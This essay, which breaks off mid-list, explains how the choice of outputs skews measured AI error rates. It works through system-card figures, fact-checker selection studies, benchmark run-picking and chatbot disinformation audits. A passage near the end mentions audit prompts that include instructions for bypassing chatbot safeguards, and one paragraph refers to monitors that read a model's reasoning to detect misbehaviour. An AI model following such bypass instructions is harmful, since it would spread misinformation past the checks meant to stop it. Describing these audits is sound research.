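# Choosing Which AI Outputs to Audit: Selection Bias, Incentives and Sampling

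## How the choice of outputs changes a measured error rate

An audit of an AI system examines its outputs, usually to find out how often the system breaks a rule or gets something wrong. An output might be one reply from a chatbot or the sequence of actions an AI agent takes to finish a task. Popular systems produce far more outputs than anyone could read, so auditors read a small share of them, or have software grade it, and report what percentage was faulty. That percentage depends on both the system and which outputs the auditors picked, just as a politician's record with fact-checkers depends on which claims the fact-checkers choose to check.

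The choice of outputs can greatly change a measured error rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026), which reports the company's tests of the model, gives two figures for harassment. On a set of difficult prompts, the model scored 0.822, meaning that 17.8% of its replies broke the rules. On conversations resembling ordinary use, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of conversation turns would potentially violate its harassment policy. The first rate is more than 300 times the second.

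### Where the two figures come from

OpenAI built the difficult set from challenging real conversations, focusing on cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. It did this because recent models scored near the top of its older, easier tests, so scores on those tests no longer showed which models were better. OpenAI warned in the card that error rates on the difficult set do not represent average production traffic, meaning the conversations and tasks real users bring to a deployed system.

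For the traffic estimate, OpenAI took conversations broadly representative of recent use of the previous model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, and removed details that could identify users. It replaced the last reply in each conversation with a new one from GPT-5.5, then used software to label violations in the new replies. OpenAI had piloted this method a month earlier. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimated that 99.9534% of that model's outputs would not violate the harassment policy, so about 0.047% would.

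The two GPT-5.5 figures also differ in unit. The 17.8% is a share of test prompts, where a nasty conversation counts once however rare such conversations are in real use. The 0.056% is a share of all conversation turns, including requests for recipes and spreadsheet formulas that are unlikely to lead to harassment. The traffic figure also counts replies that an automatic labeller would mark as potentially violating, before OpenAI's other safeguards apply. The ratio of 300 therefore gives a sense of scale but does not measure how much of the gap comes from selection alone.

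OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) again gives both failure rates on difficult prompts and forecast violation rates in traffic. The clearest comparison is for sexual content. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the family's three models, failed on 5.2% of the difficult prompts, while OpenAI forecast violations in 0.07% of its turns in traffic. The first rate is about 74 times the second. The harassment figures can no longer be compared this way, because OpenAI had merged its difficult harassment prompts with its hate prompts but forecast traffic violations for harassment alone, at 8.6 turns in every 100,000.

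OpenAI changed its method between the April estimates and that last number, and cautioned that production rates for GPT-5.5 were not comparable with the April estimates. Comparing that number with the April estimate for GPT-5.5, 56 turns in every 100,000, would suggest that harassment fell by a factor of six in three months. When OpenAI ran both models through the new method, the only statistically significant changes were in sexual content and in responses about mental health, so most of the apparent improvement in harassment came from something other than the model.

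Selection can even affect which of two models looks worse. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the failure rate for sexual content on difficult prompts fell from 5.6% to 5.2%, while the forecast rate in traffic rose from 0.05% to 0.07%. This is weak evidence by itself, because the fall may be noise and the rise passed only a lenient test (a 10% significance level, with no correction for comparing many categories). OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update covering new versions of the models, provides a stronger case. The new Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated self-harm conversations that OpenAI had designed to be hard, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm in online experiments. It said it would investigate the disparity.

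Readers do not always get both kinds of figure. The content-safety section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives results only for difficult prompts. OpenAI also simulated deployment for that model, but it used more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, which cannot show how often the model harasses members of the public.

### The terms an auditor needs

The *population* is the set of all outputs the audit is meant to describe. For the July forecast, that is every turn GPT-5.6 Sol would produce in ChatGPT. The *prevalence* of a fault is the share of the population that has it, and OpenAI's 0.07% is an estimated prevalence.

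An auditor can sample a population only from a list or log of it, which statisticians call the *sampling frame*. OpenAI, for example, used past conversations with GPT-5.5 from users who allow the company to use their data to improve models, and it excluded conversations that mix text with other media, such as images.

The *inclusion probability* of an output is the chance that the auditor selects it for review. OpenAI sampled uniformly among the conversations that remained, so each of those had the same chance of selection, and conversations outside the frame had no chance. Turns can still have unequal chances when conversations have equal ones. If an auditor picks conversations uniformly and then reviews one random turn from each, a turn in a twenty-turn conversation is one-twentieth as likely to be reviewed as the only turn in a one-turn conversation. Anyone estimating a rate per turn has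 to correct for this difference.

*Selection bias* is the error that arises when an output's chance of being reviewed is related to the quality the audit is measuring. Leaving users out of the sampling frame causes it only if the replies they get differ in quality from everyone else's. Suppose a fifth of all turns came from users who refused to share their data and so were left out of the frame, and 0.15% of those turns were faulty, compared with 0.05% of the rest. The true prevalence would be 0.07%, but a flawless random sample from the frame would put it at 0.05%. These numbers are invented, and the public cannot know whether the two groups differ in this way for ChatGPT.

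OpenAI checked the accuracy of its method by simulating GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own past traffic and comparing the result with what the model had really done. The median discrepancy across categories was a factor of 1.2, with larger errors concentrated in the rarer categories. This is decent evidence that the simulation reproduces behaviour in the traffic it samples from, but the check doesn't show whether the results hold for users who keep their data private, because both sides of the comparison exclude them.

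### How large the error is

Selection bias has an exact expression that takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose the outputs in the population are numbered from 1 to N. For each output, let y be 1 if it is faulty and 0 if it is sound, and let π be its inclusion probability. The true fault rate is then mean(y), the average of y over the whole population.

The auditor should expect to review N × mean(π) outputs, of which N × mean(πy) will be faulty. Apart from the luck of the draw, the rate among reviewed outputs is therefore:

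mean(πy) / mean(π)

The covariance of π and y is, by definition, mean(πy) − mean(π) × mean(y). It is positive when faulty outputs have a better chance of review than sound ones, negative when they have a worse chance, and zero when the chance of review has nothing to do with faults. Dividing the covariance by mean(π) gives the identity:

**rate among reviewed outputs − true rate = cov(π, y) / mean(π)**

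So unequal chances of selection don't bias the measured error rate as long as they are unrelated to faults. An auditor who reads ten times as many of Tuesday's outputs as of Wednesday's will still get the right error rate if the system is equally reliable on both days. In OpenAI's difficult set, selection is related to faults by design. The company chose prompts on which earlier models had done poorly, and a new model from the same family is likely to do poorly on many of them too.

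Audits usually cover a tiny share of outputs, so the denominator, mean(π), is small. Dividing by it can turn a covariance that looks negligible into a very large error in the measured rate.

Suppose a system has produced 10,000 outputs, 100 of them faulty. A reviewer chooses which outputs to check from user complaints and other hints, so she sees half of the faulty outputs but only 2% of the sound ones.

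| | Faulty | Sound | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs in the population | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Chance of review | 50% | 2% | 2.48% on average |
| Outputs the reviewer sees | 50 | 198 | 248 |

The reviewer finds 50 faults in 248 outputs, a rate of 20.2%, when the true rate is 1%. The identity accounts for the whole difference. Mean(πy) is 50/10,000, or 0.005. Subtracting 0.0248 × 0.01 leaves a covariance of 0.004752. Dividing that by 0.0248 gives 0.192, the difference of 19.2 percentage points between the measured and true rates.

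Reviewing more outputs in the same way does not correct the measured error rate. If the reviewer doubles the effort, seeing all 100 faulty outputs and 4% of the sound ones, the result is 100 faults in 496 outputs, which is again 20.2%. A bigger log does not correct the rate either. With a million outputs, 10,000 of them faulty, a reviewer with the original habits finds 5,000 faults in 24,800 reviews, which is still 20.2%.

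If the true odds of a fault are 1 to 99 and the reviewer is 25 times as likely to see a faulty output as a sound one, the odds among reviewed outputs are 25 to 99. Reviewing more outputs doesn't change these odds unless it also changes the factor of 25. An auditor who knows the factor can divide the observed odds by it to recover the true odds, which is the idea behind weighting. Reading every output reduces the factor to 1.

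Extra reviews make the wrong answer look more trustworthy. The usual 95% margin of error around 20.2% is about five points either way with 248 reviews and half a point with 24,800, and neither range comes close to 1%.

For an engineer who wants to repair the system, the reviewer's complaint-based selection is much better than a random one. Following complaints turned up 50 faulty outputs among 248. A random draw of 248 from the original 10,000 would contain two or three on average, and about one time in twelve it would contain none. The biased selection is a problem only when somebody quotes 20.2% as the prevalence of faulty outputs.

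Selection can also make the measured error rate too low. If faulty outputs had a 0.5% chance of review and sound ones kept their 2% chance, the reviewer would find an average of half a fault in about 198 outputs, and the measured rate would average around 0.25%. An auditor who sees mostly what a company is happy to show could get a similarly low rate even if they judged every output correctly.

### Selection, judgement and publication

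Three different things can go wrong in an audit, and fixing one does little to fix the others. People who distrust an audit often call it "biased" without saying what went wrong.

An error rate can mislead because the auditor chose unrepresentative outputs, as described so far, or because someone misreports the result after the audit. If a journalist reported that GPT-5.5 harasses people in 17.8% of conversations, the error would be the journalist's, because OpenAI attached a clear warning to its difficult prompts.

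The auditor may instead have misjudged an output. This happened to OpenAI in April, when GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on difficult hate prompts, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company investigated and found that the lower score came from requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Such translations do not violate its policies. Reviewing the same replies again corrected the error, which a better sample of prompts would not have done.

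Grading mistakes distort a measured error rate most when faults are rare, as they are in ordinary traffic. A grader might catch every real violation but wrongly flag one sound reply in a thousand. Among 1,000 replies to difficult prompts, of which 178 are faulty, it would add about one false alarm, which barely changes the measured rate. Among 100,000 ordinary turns, of which 56 are faulty, it would add about 100, nearly tripling the measured rate. A representative sample therefore needs a more accurate grader than a sample of difficult prompts does. In the July card, OpenAI acknowledged that its automatic labels may be imprecise, especially for rare behaviour.

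Finally, someone may publish only some of the results. Suppose ten auditors each draw a fair random sample of 248 from the 10,000 outputs above and judge every output correctly, and the company releases only the most flattering report. There is about a 57% chance that at least one of the ten found no faults, in which case the public would read that the system had a fault rate of zero. Exposing the problem would require a list of all the audits, because checking that one auditor's sample and judgements would reveal nothing wrong.

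Real cases are seldom so crude, and a judgement about the quality of a test can affect the decision about what to publish. In March OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking had done substantially worse on two groups of tests of whether a monitor, here software that reads a model's written reasoning, can detect misbehaviour. After reading through examples, its staff concluded that faulty grading probably explained much of the decline, and the company said it would leave both groups out of future cards until it had better versions. OpenAI omitted them from the April card, noted the reason, and described GPT-5.5 as comparable to its other recent models on the average of the remaining tests. That may well be the right way to handle a broken test, but the April average covers a different set of tests from the March one, and readers can allow for the change only because OpenAI disclosed it.

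## What studies of fact-checkers show

Fact-checkers had to choose what to check long before AI companies did. Politicians and social media users make far more claims than anyone could check, so fact-checking organisations pick some and publish a verdict on each. Readers add up the verdicts to draw conclusions about a politician or a party. Researchers have good evidence that the choice of claims heavily skews these totals towards false verdicts, but it is much less clear whether it also favours a political party.

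### How fact-checkers choose claims

PolitiFact, an American nonprofit, rates statements on a six-point scale from "true" to "pants on fire". According to *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023), PolitiFact's staff ask five questions when deciding what to check. Does the statement rest on a verifiable fact? Does it seem misleading or sound wrong? Is it significant? Are people likely to repeat it? Would a typical person wonder whether it was true?

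PolitiFact asks whether a statement sounds wrong when deciding what to check. If its staff's suspicions are better than chance, a false statement is more likely to be selected than a true one.

Fact-checking organisations choose claims in different ways. Snopes covers rumours of every kind and mostly chooses those that interest its readers. FactCheck.org looks for claims of national significance and typically drops those that appear to be true. The Washington Post's Fact Checker usually relies on readers' tips, but during Donald Trump's first term it tried to examine everything he said in public. Its database of his statements has 30,573 entries, all false or misleading, because the newspaper left out statements it judged true.

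When choosing what to check, the British charity Full Fact considers whether a claim could harm people, how widely it has spread, whether it concerns a matter of public debate and whether it would make an instructive example. It also checks posts that Facebook and Instagram users have flagged. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, a report on 112 of the charity's articles, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) add that fact-checkers abandon some investigations that prove inconclusive or uncover no misinformation. The four researchers, three of whom work at Full Fact, acknowledge that this biases published checks towards false claims and clear-cut cases.

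Fact-checkers look for falsehoods and are more likely to publish when they find one. All 112 articles concerned content that may have involved AI, and all of that content was false in some way, but because of this selection the articles can't be used to estimate how often AI-generated content is false. Suspected or confirmed AI content made up 24% of Full Fact's checks in the study period, and would have made up 8% a year earlier. AI fakes may have become three times as common relative to other misinformation, or Full Fact may have become better at spotting them or keener to write about them.

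### How far selection skews the verdicts

Measuring the skew requires a set of claims that fact-checkers did not choose. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) uses one from the social network X, where users can reply to a post and ask Grok, the platform's AI assistant, whether the post is true. Grok answers most such requests, so users decide what it checks.

Wack and Warren took a 10% random sample of the replies in January and February 2026 that addressed Grok with phrases such as "is this true", which gave them 47,899 requests. They dropped posts that had since disappeared and posts that were themselves replies, leaving 29,294. They used another AI model, Claude, to sort Grok's answers into true, false, mixed and declined. Grok rated 19,042 posts either true or false, 51.4% of them true.

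The comparison dataset contains English-language fact-checks that 39 professional organisations published between 1995 and 2025. Only 8.0% of about 116,000 verdicts were "true", or 11% counting "mostly true". Among the 26 organisations with at least 500 checks, the median share of "true" verdicts was 1.1%. The overall share fell from 13% in 2015–2018 to 5% in 2022–2024.

The comparison of 51.4% with 8.0% slightly overstates the gap, because the professional total includes partly true and misleading claims while Grok's total leaves out mixed verdicts. Of all the posts Grok answered, it rated 40.0% true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and gave no verdict on the rest. The 40.0% rated true is still five times the professional share.

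The odds method from the previous section shows how strong a preference this would take. If professionals had drawn their claims from a pool like the posts that Grok's users questioned, they would have had to publish checks of untrue or partly true claims at about eight times the rate of true ones to end up with 8% true verdicts. This figure is only an illustration, because professionals work from other pools, in other years and on other platforms.

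Wisconsin Watch is an exception to this pattern in the professional dataset. It answers readers' questions with a yes or a no, and 73.7% of its checks had a verdict of true. Professional fact-checkers can evidently publish many true verdicts when readers supply the questions.

X's Community Notes programme falls in between. Volunteers write notes on posts, labelling each post either misleading or not misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. On the posts in the sample, 27.3% of the notes labelled the post not misleading. Raters marked those notes helpful more often than the ones alleging a problem (60.6% of ratings against 50.0%), but X's rules bar them from display. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, supply separate figures for PolitiFact and Snopes, which complete the comparison:

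| Source of verdicts | Who picks the claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin Watch | Readers ask questions | 73.7% |
| Grok, true and false verdicts only | Users ask about posts | 51.4% |
| Grok, all answers | Users ask about posts | 40.0% |
| Snopes | Staff, guided by reader interest | 29% (including mostly true) |
| Community Notes written on the same posts as Grok's | Volunteers | 27.3% (not misleading) |
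| PolitiFact | Staff | 11% (including mostly true) |
| 39 professional organisations | Mostly staff | 8.0% |
| Community Notes on display | Volunteers, then X's display rule | 0% |

In Community Notes, too, small preferences multiply from one stage to the next. Volunteers wrote notes alleging a problem with 25.4% of the posts that Grok judged false and 10.0% of those it judged true. Among the posts that received such notes, a note was displayed on 27.5% of the false ones and 15.5% of the true ones. So 7.0% of all the false posts carried a displayed note, compared with 1.6% of all the true ones. Part of this gap comes from judgement rather than selection, because a volunteer who writes such a note has already decided that the post is misleading.

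Wack and Warren had to treat Grok's verdicts as the truth, although Grok makes mistakes. They gave a sample of the posts to a second AI system, Perplexity, which agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones, excluding posts Perplexity could not resolve. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so the overall share of posts judged true is more reliable than the individual verdicts. Grok judged the post true in 46.9% of requests, and treating Perplexity as correct raises that share to 50.2%. This check would not detect mistakes that both systems make.

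The questioned posts are also a selected group. Users ask about posts they have seen and have some reason to doubt, so 51.4% does not estimate the accuracy of posts on X. Claude classed 24.4% of the requests as rhetorical or as containing no question, though excluding them raised the true share only to 53.2%. About 11.5% of the posts were no longer available when the researchers collected them in August, and if people delete false posts more often than true ones, the true share is too high. The study also covers only two months on one platform. None of these problems looks large enough to explain the gap between 40% and 8%, but they do mean that Grok's figure cannot be treated as the right answer that professionals missed.

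### Whether selection favours a party

An older argument concerns party bias. Smart Politics (2011), a politics site at the University of Minnesota, tallied about a year of PolitiFact's ratings and found that 76% of the falsehoods came from Republicans and 22% from Democrats. PolitiFact had given one of its three lowest ratings to 52.9% of Republican statements, compared with about a quarter of Democratic ones. Because the ratings cover only the statements PolitiFact chose, they can't show whether Republicans said more false things that year or PolitiFact picked out more of their false statements.

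Greene, Pisharody and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans*, addressed part of the question by including politicians whom PolitiFact had not checked. They counted the checks each member of Congress received each year from 2018 to 2021. A fifth of the members received 90% of the checks, and most received none. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont received more than all the members from 22 states combined.

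Fame explained much of this concentration. Congressional leaders, a group that included recent presidential candidates, received about two more checks a year than other members, after controlling for party, news coverage, time in office, social media activity and the quality of what members posted. Members whom the Associated Press mentioned more often also received more checks. Being a Republican made almost no difference, adding only 0.03 checks a year.

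That estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.09 fewer checks a year to 0.16 more, and the average member received only 0.38. The data are compatible with PolitiFact checking Republicans about a quarter less often than similar Democrats, or about two-fifths more often. They are evidence against a large party gap in the number of checks, but they don't rule out a moderate one.

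A more basic limit is that Greene and colleagues counted checks and did not look at which statements PolitiFact chose or how it rated them. PolitiFact could check both parties equally often while picking one side's most dubious statements and the other's soundest. The counts therefore cannot fully support the researchers' conclusion that selection is unlikely to create partisan bias in measures built on fact-checks.

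Chuai, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?*, searched for the names of 3,703 politicians in 35,014 statements that PolitiFact and Snopes had checked between 2008 and 2023. Compared with true statements, false ones had 88.1% higher odds of mentioning Democrats and 26.5% lower odds of mentioning Republicans. "False" here includes half-true and mixed ratings, but the pattern remained when those were excluded.

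These figures concern the politicians mentioned in a statement, who often did not make it. A false rumour about Joe Biden counts as a mention of a Democrat, whoever spread it, so the asymmetry does not mean that fact-checkers catch Democrats lying more often. When Chuai and colleagues combined party mentions with a count of words expressing contempt, anger or disgust, false statements leaned slightly pro-Republican on average and true ones slightly pro-Democratic.

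This pattern may arise because more false attacks on Democrats than on Republicans circulate, or because fact-checkers are quicker to take up a false attack on a Democrat. The dataset can't be used to separate these explanations, because it includes only statements that fact-checkers chose and none that they passed over.

In *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024) searched for fact-checks of 135 false, misleading or unsubstantiated rumours about the 2022 US midterm elections. Other researchers had recorded these rumours on X as they spread. Fact-checkers had covered 63 of them, including 59 of the 113 that mainly right-leaning users promoted (52%) and 4 of the 19 that mainly left-leaning users promoted (21%).

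The gap shrank once the researchers accounted for the kind of claim. Fact-checkers covered all 9 rumours about statistically improbable results, but only 6 of 32 about voters being prevented from voting. Rumours about results can be checked against public vote counts, while a story about what happened to one voter at one polling place is hard to confirm or refute. How easily a rumour could be checked seems to have mattered more than party or popularity, since viral rumours were not much more likely than others to be checked. The study included only 19 left-leaning rumours, so it could easily have missed a modest party preference. It also included no true claims, so it cannot show whether fact-checkers treat the parties' accurate statements alike.

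Adjusting for the kind of claim helps to answer whether fact-checkers are partisan, but it doesn't correct the bias in a count of fact-checked election rumours meant to show which side spreads more of them. Right-leaning rumours were about two and a half times as likely to be fact-checked. This distorts the count equally whether fact-checkers were prejudiced or sensibly preferred claims that public records can settle, because the covariance in the previous section's identity doesn't depend on motive.

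### What agreement between fact-checkers can prove

Separate fact-checking organisations usually reach the same verdicts on the claims they share, as defenders of fact-checking often point out, but they share few claims. Lee and colleagues matched 11,639 Snopes articles with 10,710 from PolitiFact, covering January 2016 to August 2022. Only 749 of the Snopes claims, or 6.4%, had a counterpart at PolitiFact. The two organisations gave identical ratings to 521 of these, about 70%.

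The researchers read the other 228 pairs and found a real contradiction in only one, which depended on the meaning of "anyone" in a column by the Republican politician Ben Carson. The two organisations' rating scales accounted for 98 of the differences, and emphasis accounted for 59. In 13 cases Snopes had called a claim unproven and PolitiFact had called it false, which the researchers attributed to timing. The other 57 pairs contained different claims. One of these paired a statement that five people died in the 2021 Capitol riot with one that only one person had died that day.

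Markowitz and colleagues found far more overlap when one organisation, The Washington Post, tried to cover everything. Its database included 77.4% of the 513 statements by Trump as president that PolitiFact rated half true or worse. Snopes and FactCheck.org were more selective. In a random sample of 100 of PolitiFact's checks of Trump, Snopes had covered 8 of the statements and FactCheck.org 21, and neither disagreed with PolitiFact about whether a statement was true.

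Some of this agreement is automatic because of what fact-checkers choose to publish. The Post's database contains only false and misleading statements, so if the Post had checked a statement that PolitiFact faulted and found it true, the researchers would have counted it as unchecked, not as a disagreement. They partly covered this gap by searching the database for the 64 Trump statements that PolitiFact had rated true or mostly true, and found only one. FactCheck.org drops claims that appear true, which similarly removes many cases in which it might have disagreed with a harsh rating elsewhere.

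Agreement looks weaker when fact-checkers do not choose the claims. Wack and Warren cite a 2026 study by Renault and colleagues, who hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts that users had put to AI assistants. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only 59.3% of the time, though choosing among true, false and uncertain leaves more room for disagreement than choosing between true and false. The result still suggests that organisations agree so often partly because they choose claims with clear answers. Lee and colleagues summarise a 2018 study by Lim, which similarly found that PolitiFact and the Post agreed on obvious truths and falsehoods from the 2016 presidential candidates, but less often on ambiguous statements.

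An academic dispute about what agreement means began when Uscinski and Butler (2013) attacked the whole practice of fact-checking in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*. They objected that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as a single fact, and rate predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the events have happened. They attributed these habits to a belief that facts are never ambiguous, which in their view leads fact-checkers to mistake real political disagreement for lying. They also criticised how fact-checkers select statements.

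Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that the critics' own examples were poorly selected. They came from outlets that do not check facts regularly or consistently, and the critics had not measured how common the bad practices were. The objection is fair, because a few poor checks from occasional practitioners are weak evidence about fact-checking as a whole. Amazeen also presented a study in which fact-checkers' verdicts were highly consistent.

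Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)*, answered that consistency does not establish accuracy, because fact-checkers who share political biases would also agree. Uscinski is right about the logic, but does not show that shared bias causes the agreement. Agreement rules out some problems, such as careless or arbitrary grading, but not shared bias. A better test would compare fact-checkers with opposing politics, or compare verdicts with records that leave no room for interpretation.

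Agreement between fact-checkers about verdicts is not evidence of how they select claims. Suppose two fact-checkers never make a mistake but look only for falsehoods. They would agree on every claim they both checked, and every claim in their published records would be false. Comparing their verdicts would reveal nothing about the true claims that both had passed over.

Overlap in the claims that fact-checkers choose is no better a test of whether their choices are representative. Two organisations with the same skewed criteria would choose many of the same claims, so high overlap doesn't rule out severe bias. If two fact-checkers each drew 1% of a huge pool of claims at random, only about 1% of either one's claims would appear in the other's sample, even though both samples would be sound. The 6.4% overlap between Snopes and PolitiFact shows that they choose differently, but not whether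 either choice is representative.

### What a record of ratings can support

A fact-checker's verdict on a claim can be right even if its choice of claims is skewed. For example, PolitiFact rated a claim that members of Congress had given themselves a 21% pay raise as mostly false. Their salaries had not changed since 2009, although their office budgets had gone up. Anyone who doubts the rating can look up the salaries, whatever PolitiFact's reason for picking that claim.

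Selection becomes a problem when someone adds up the ratings. In the 2011 tally, about 53% of the Republican statements PolitiFact checked received low ratings, compared with 25% of the Democratic ones. Estimating what share of all statements by each party deserved a low rating requires knowing how much more likely PolitiFact was to check a statement that deserved one than a statement that did not. Nobody has measured this for either party. The table gives three invented possibilities, each of which would produce the published tally.

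| Republican statements deserving a low rating | Democratic statements deserving a low rating | How many times likelier PolitiFact was to check them: Republicans | The same for Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.2% | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 10% | 10 | 3 |
| 5.3% | 10% | 20 | 3 |

In the top row, PolitiFact treats the parties alike and Republicans deserve low ratings about three times as often as Democrats. In the middle row the parties are equally truthful, and in the bottom row Republicans are more truthful. All three cases would produce the same tally, but they are not equally plausible. Chuai and colleagues cite several studies in which Americans on the right were more likely to believe and share misinformation, which fits the top row best. But a reader who favours the top row is relying on that outside evidence, most of which concerns the public rather than politicians' own statements.

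The same applies to an individual politician's scorecard. If PolitiFact has rated 60% of a senator's checked statements false, the senator has made at least those false statements, but the percentage of all the senator's statements that are false could be far lower. Comparing the 60% with a colleague's 30% is valid only if PolitiFact chose both sets of statements in the same way.

As a partial remedy, Greene and colleagues propose that fact-checkers also check a random sample of members of Congress, stratified by state and seniority so that obscure members from neglected states are fairly represented. They also propose that fact-checkers publish the statements they considered and their criteria for deciding whether a statement was checkable.

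Selecting politicians at random would correct the focus on famous people, but fact-checkers could still pick each politician's most suspicious remark. To estimate a truthfulness rate, they would also have to sample randomly from each selected politician's checkable statements and reach a verdict on every statement sampled. Much of that work would confirm accurate statements, and few people want to read those confirmations. Greene and colleagues suggest random checks only as an addition, so fact-checkers could keep pursuing the claims they most suspect.

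## Who chooses the outputs and what they gain from the choice

Fact-checkers collect mostly false claims because they look for them. People who choose AI outputs to audit have more varied motives. A company selling a model gains from good results, while a journalist gains from a striking failure. Knowing who chose the outputs helps a reader guess whether a figure is too high or too low, but the guess is sometimes wrong.

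### Developers

A developer chooses which demonstrations to show the public, which tests to include in a launch announcement and which of several runs to use for the published score. These choices tend to make the model look better than it is. The size of this effect is easy to calculate for the choice of run.

Suppose a model's true score on a test is 70, and chance moves each run up or down with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the developer runs the test five times and publishes the best result, the published score will be about 2.3 points too high on average, because the highest of five independent, normally distributed results lies on average 1.163 standard deviations above the true score. The best of two runs is 1.1 points too high on average, and the best of ten is 3.1 points too high. If a rival with an equally good model runs the test only once, the first developer will appear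 to be ahead five times out of six.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues studied Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. They found that some developers could enter many private versions of a model and make only one public. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. The researchers also entered two identical copies of one small model, and their Arena scores differed by 17 points.

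The Arena's operators replied that private versions differ in quality, so a developer who picks the highest scorer is partly picking a better model. They also said that a released model keeps collecting new votes. Both points have some merit. If the true differences between five versions have a standard deviation of 2 points, the same as the noise, the winner will score about 3.3 points above the average version, and half of that lead will be real. The other half comes from noise, and new votes will gradually dilute it. Discarding the votes used to pick the winner would remove it immediately. A developer can do the same with any benchmark by choosing a version on one set of runs and reporting its score on another.

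The setup of a test can affect a score much more than luck. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it promoted a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explained that ARC Prize, which makes the benchmark, had run the model with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls its tools and what the model retains between requests. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which gives every model the same minimal interface. It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Even with its reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness.

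Both scores are genuine, and any developer who buys access to the model can use the same features. But the comparison that spread was misleading, because it set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had run in the standard harness. In that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still far above Sol's score. TNW admitted repeating the unequal comparison in its launch coverage.

OpenAI also altered five figures in its launch announcement after publishing it, as Fortune found by comparing archived copies. Astra's listed hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The listed score of Fable 5.1, a model from the rival company Anthropic, on the mathematics test FrontierMath went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations carry a few points of noise, depending on the version of the model, the setup and the run. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic,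 so the edits are weak evidence of a plan to deceive. But a few points of noise are enough for a company to gain by picking among runs, and readers can't correct for that unless the company says how many runs it made.

The choice of benchmark matters too. Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs its own tests, gave Astra 61 on its general index, the same as the model Astra replaced and five points below Fable 5.1.

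Developers sometimes choose outputs that make them look worse, as OpenAI did with its difficult prompts. This gives them a test that can still show improvement, but critics may quote the poor result without the developer's caveat.

### Critics: the dispute over Russian disinformation

Critics need failures to write about, so they ask questions likely to produce them. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites and catalogues false claims, tested ten chatbots on false stories spread by the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Kremlin propaganda. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reported that 33% of replies repeated the stories. That October, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, reported a rate of 5%.

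| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| When | Published 6 March 2025 | Tested on 22 April 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Grok) |
| Prompts | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 13 neutral questions, 5 of them adapted from NewsGuard |
| Replies | 450 | 416 |
| What counted as a failure | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat urging caution | Confirming the claim |
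| Failures | 151 (33.6%) | 21 (5.0%) |

The most obvious difference is the wording of the prompts. NewsGuard put each claim as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and as a "malign" request meant to generate misinformation, sometimes with instructions for bypassing the chatbot's safeguards. For example, it asked why Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social. Six of the ten chatbots accepted the premise, although there had been no ban and the app had never been available in Ukraine. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned it. Their *Full list of prompts and an example of a request* shows that they also told the chatbots to begin with "yes" or "no" and to list their sources.

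NewsGuard's later audits show how much the wording of prompts affects the results. Blachez (2026), in *Mistral's Le Chat, Europe's Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods*, tested the French chatbot on false claims about the war in Iran. NewsGuard reported that, with French prompts, it repeated 1 claim in 10 when asked neutrally, 7 in 10 when the question was leading and 9 in 10 when the request was malign. In a separate test of voice assistants, NewsGuard found that ChatGPT repeated false claims in 13 of 60 replies. It did so in half of its replies to malign prompts, which accounts for 10 of the 13 and leaves 3 failures in 40 replies to neutral and leading prompts.

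The March 2025 report gave only an overall percentage. If the chatbots had failed on 5% of the neutral prompts, a 48% failure rate on the other prompts would have produced NewsGuard's total. That rate is well within the range of NewsGuard's later results, so the wording of the prompts alone could explain the whole gap.

It may not be the full explanation, because chatbots also did badly on some of NewsGuard's neutral questions. In response to one, four of the ten chatbots wrongly confirmed that fighters from Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump. Alyukov and colleagues asked the same question in the same words. The five questions they took from NewsGuard produced 160 of their replies, so even if all 21 failures came from those five, the failure rate for them would be 13%. But NewsGuard picked the Azov question as an example, and the average failure rate for its neutral questions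 may have been much lower than four in ten.

Other differences could have contributed:

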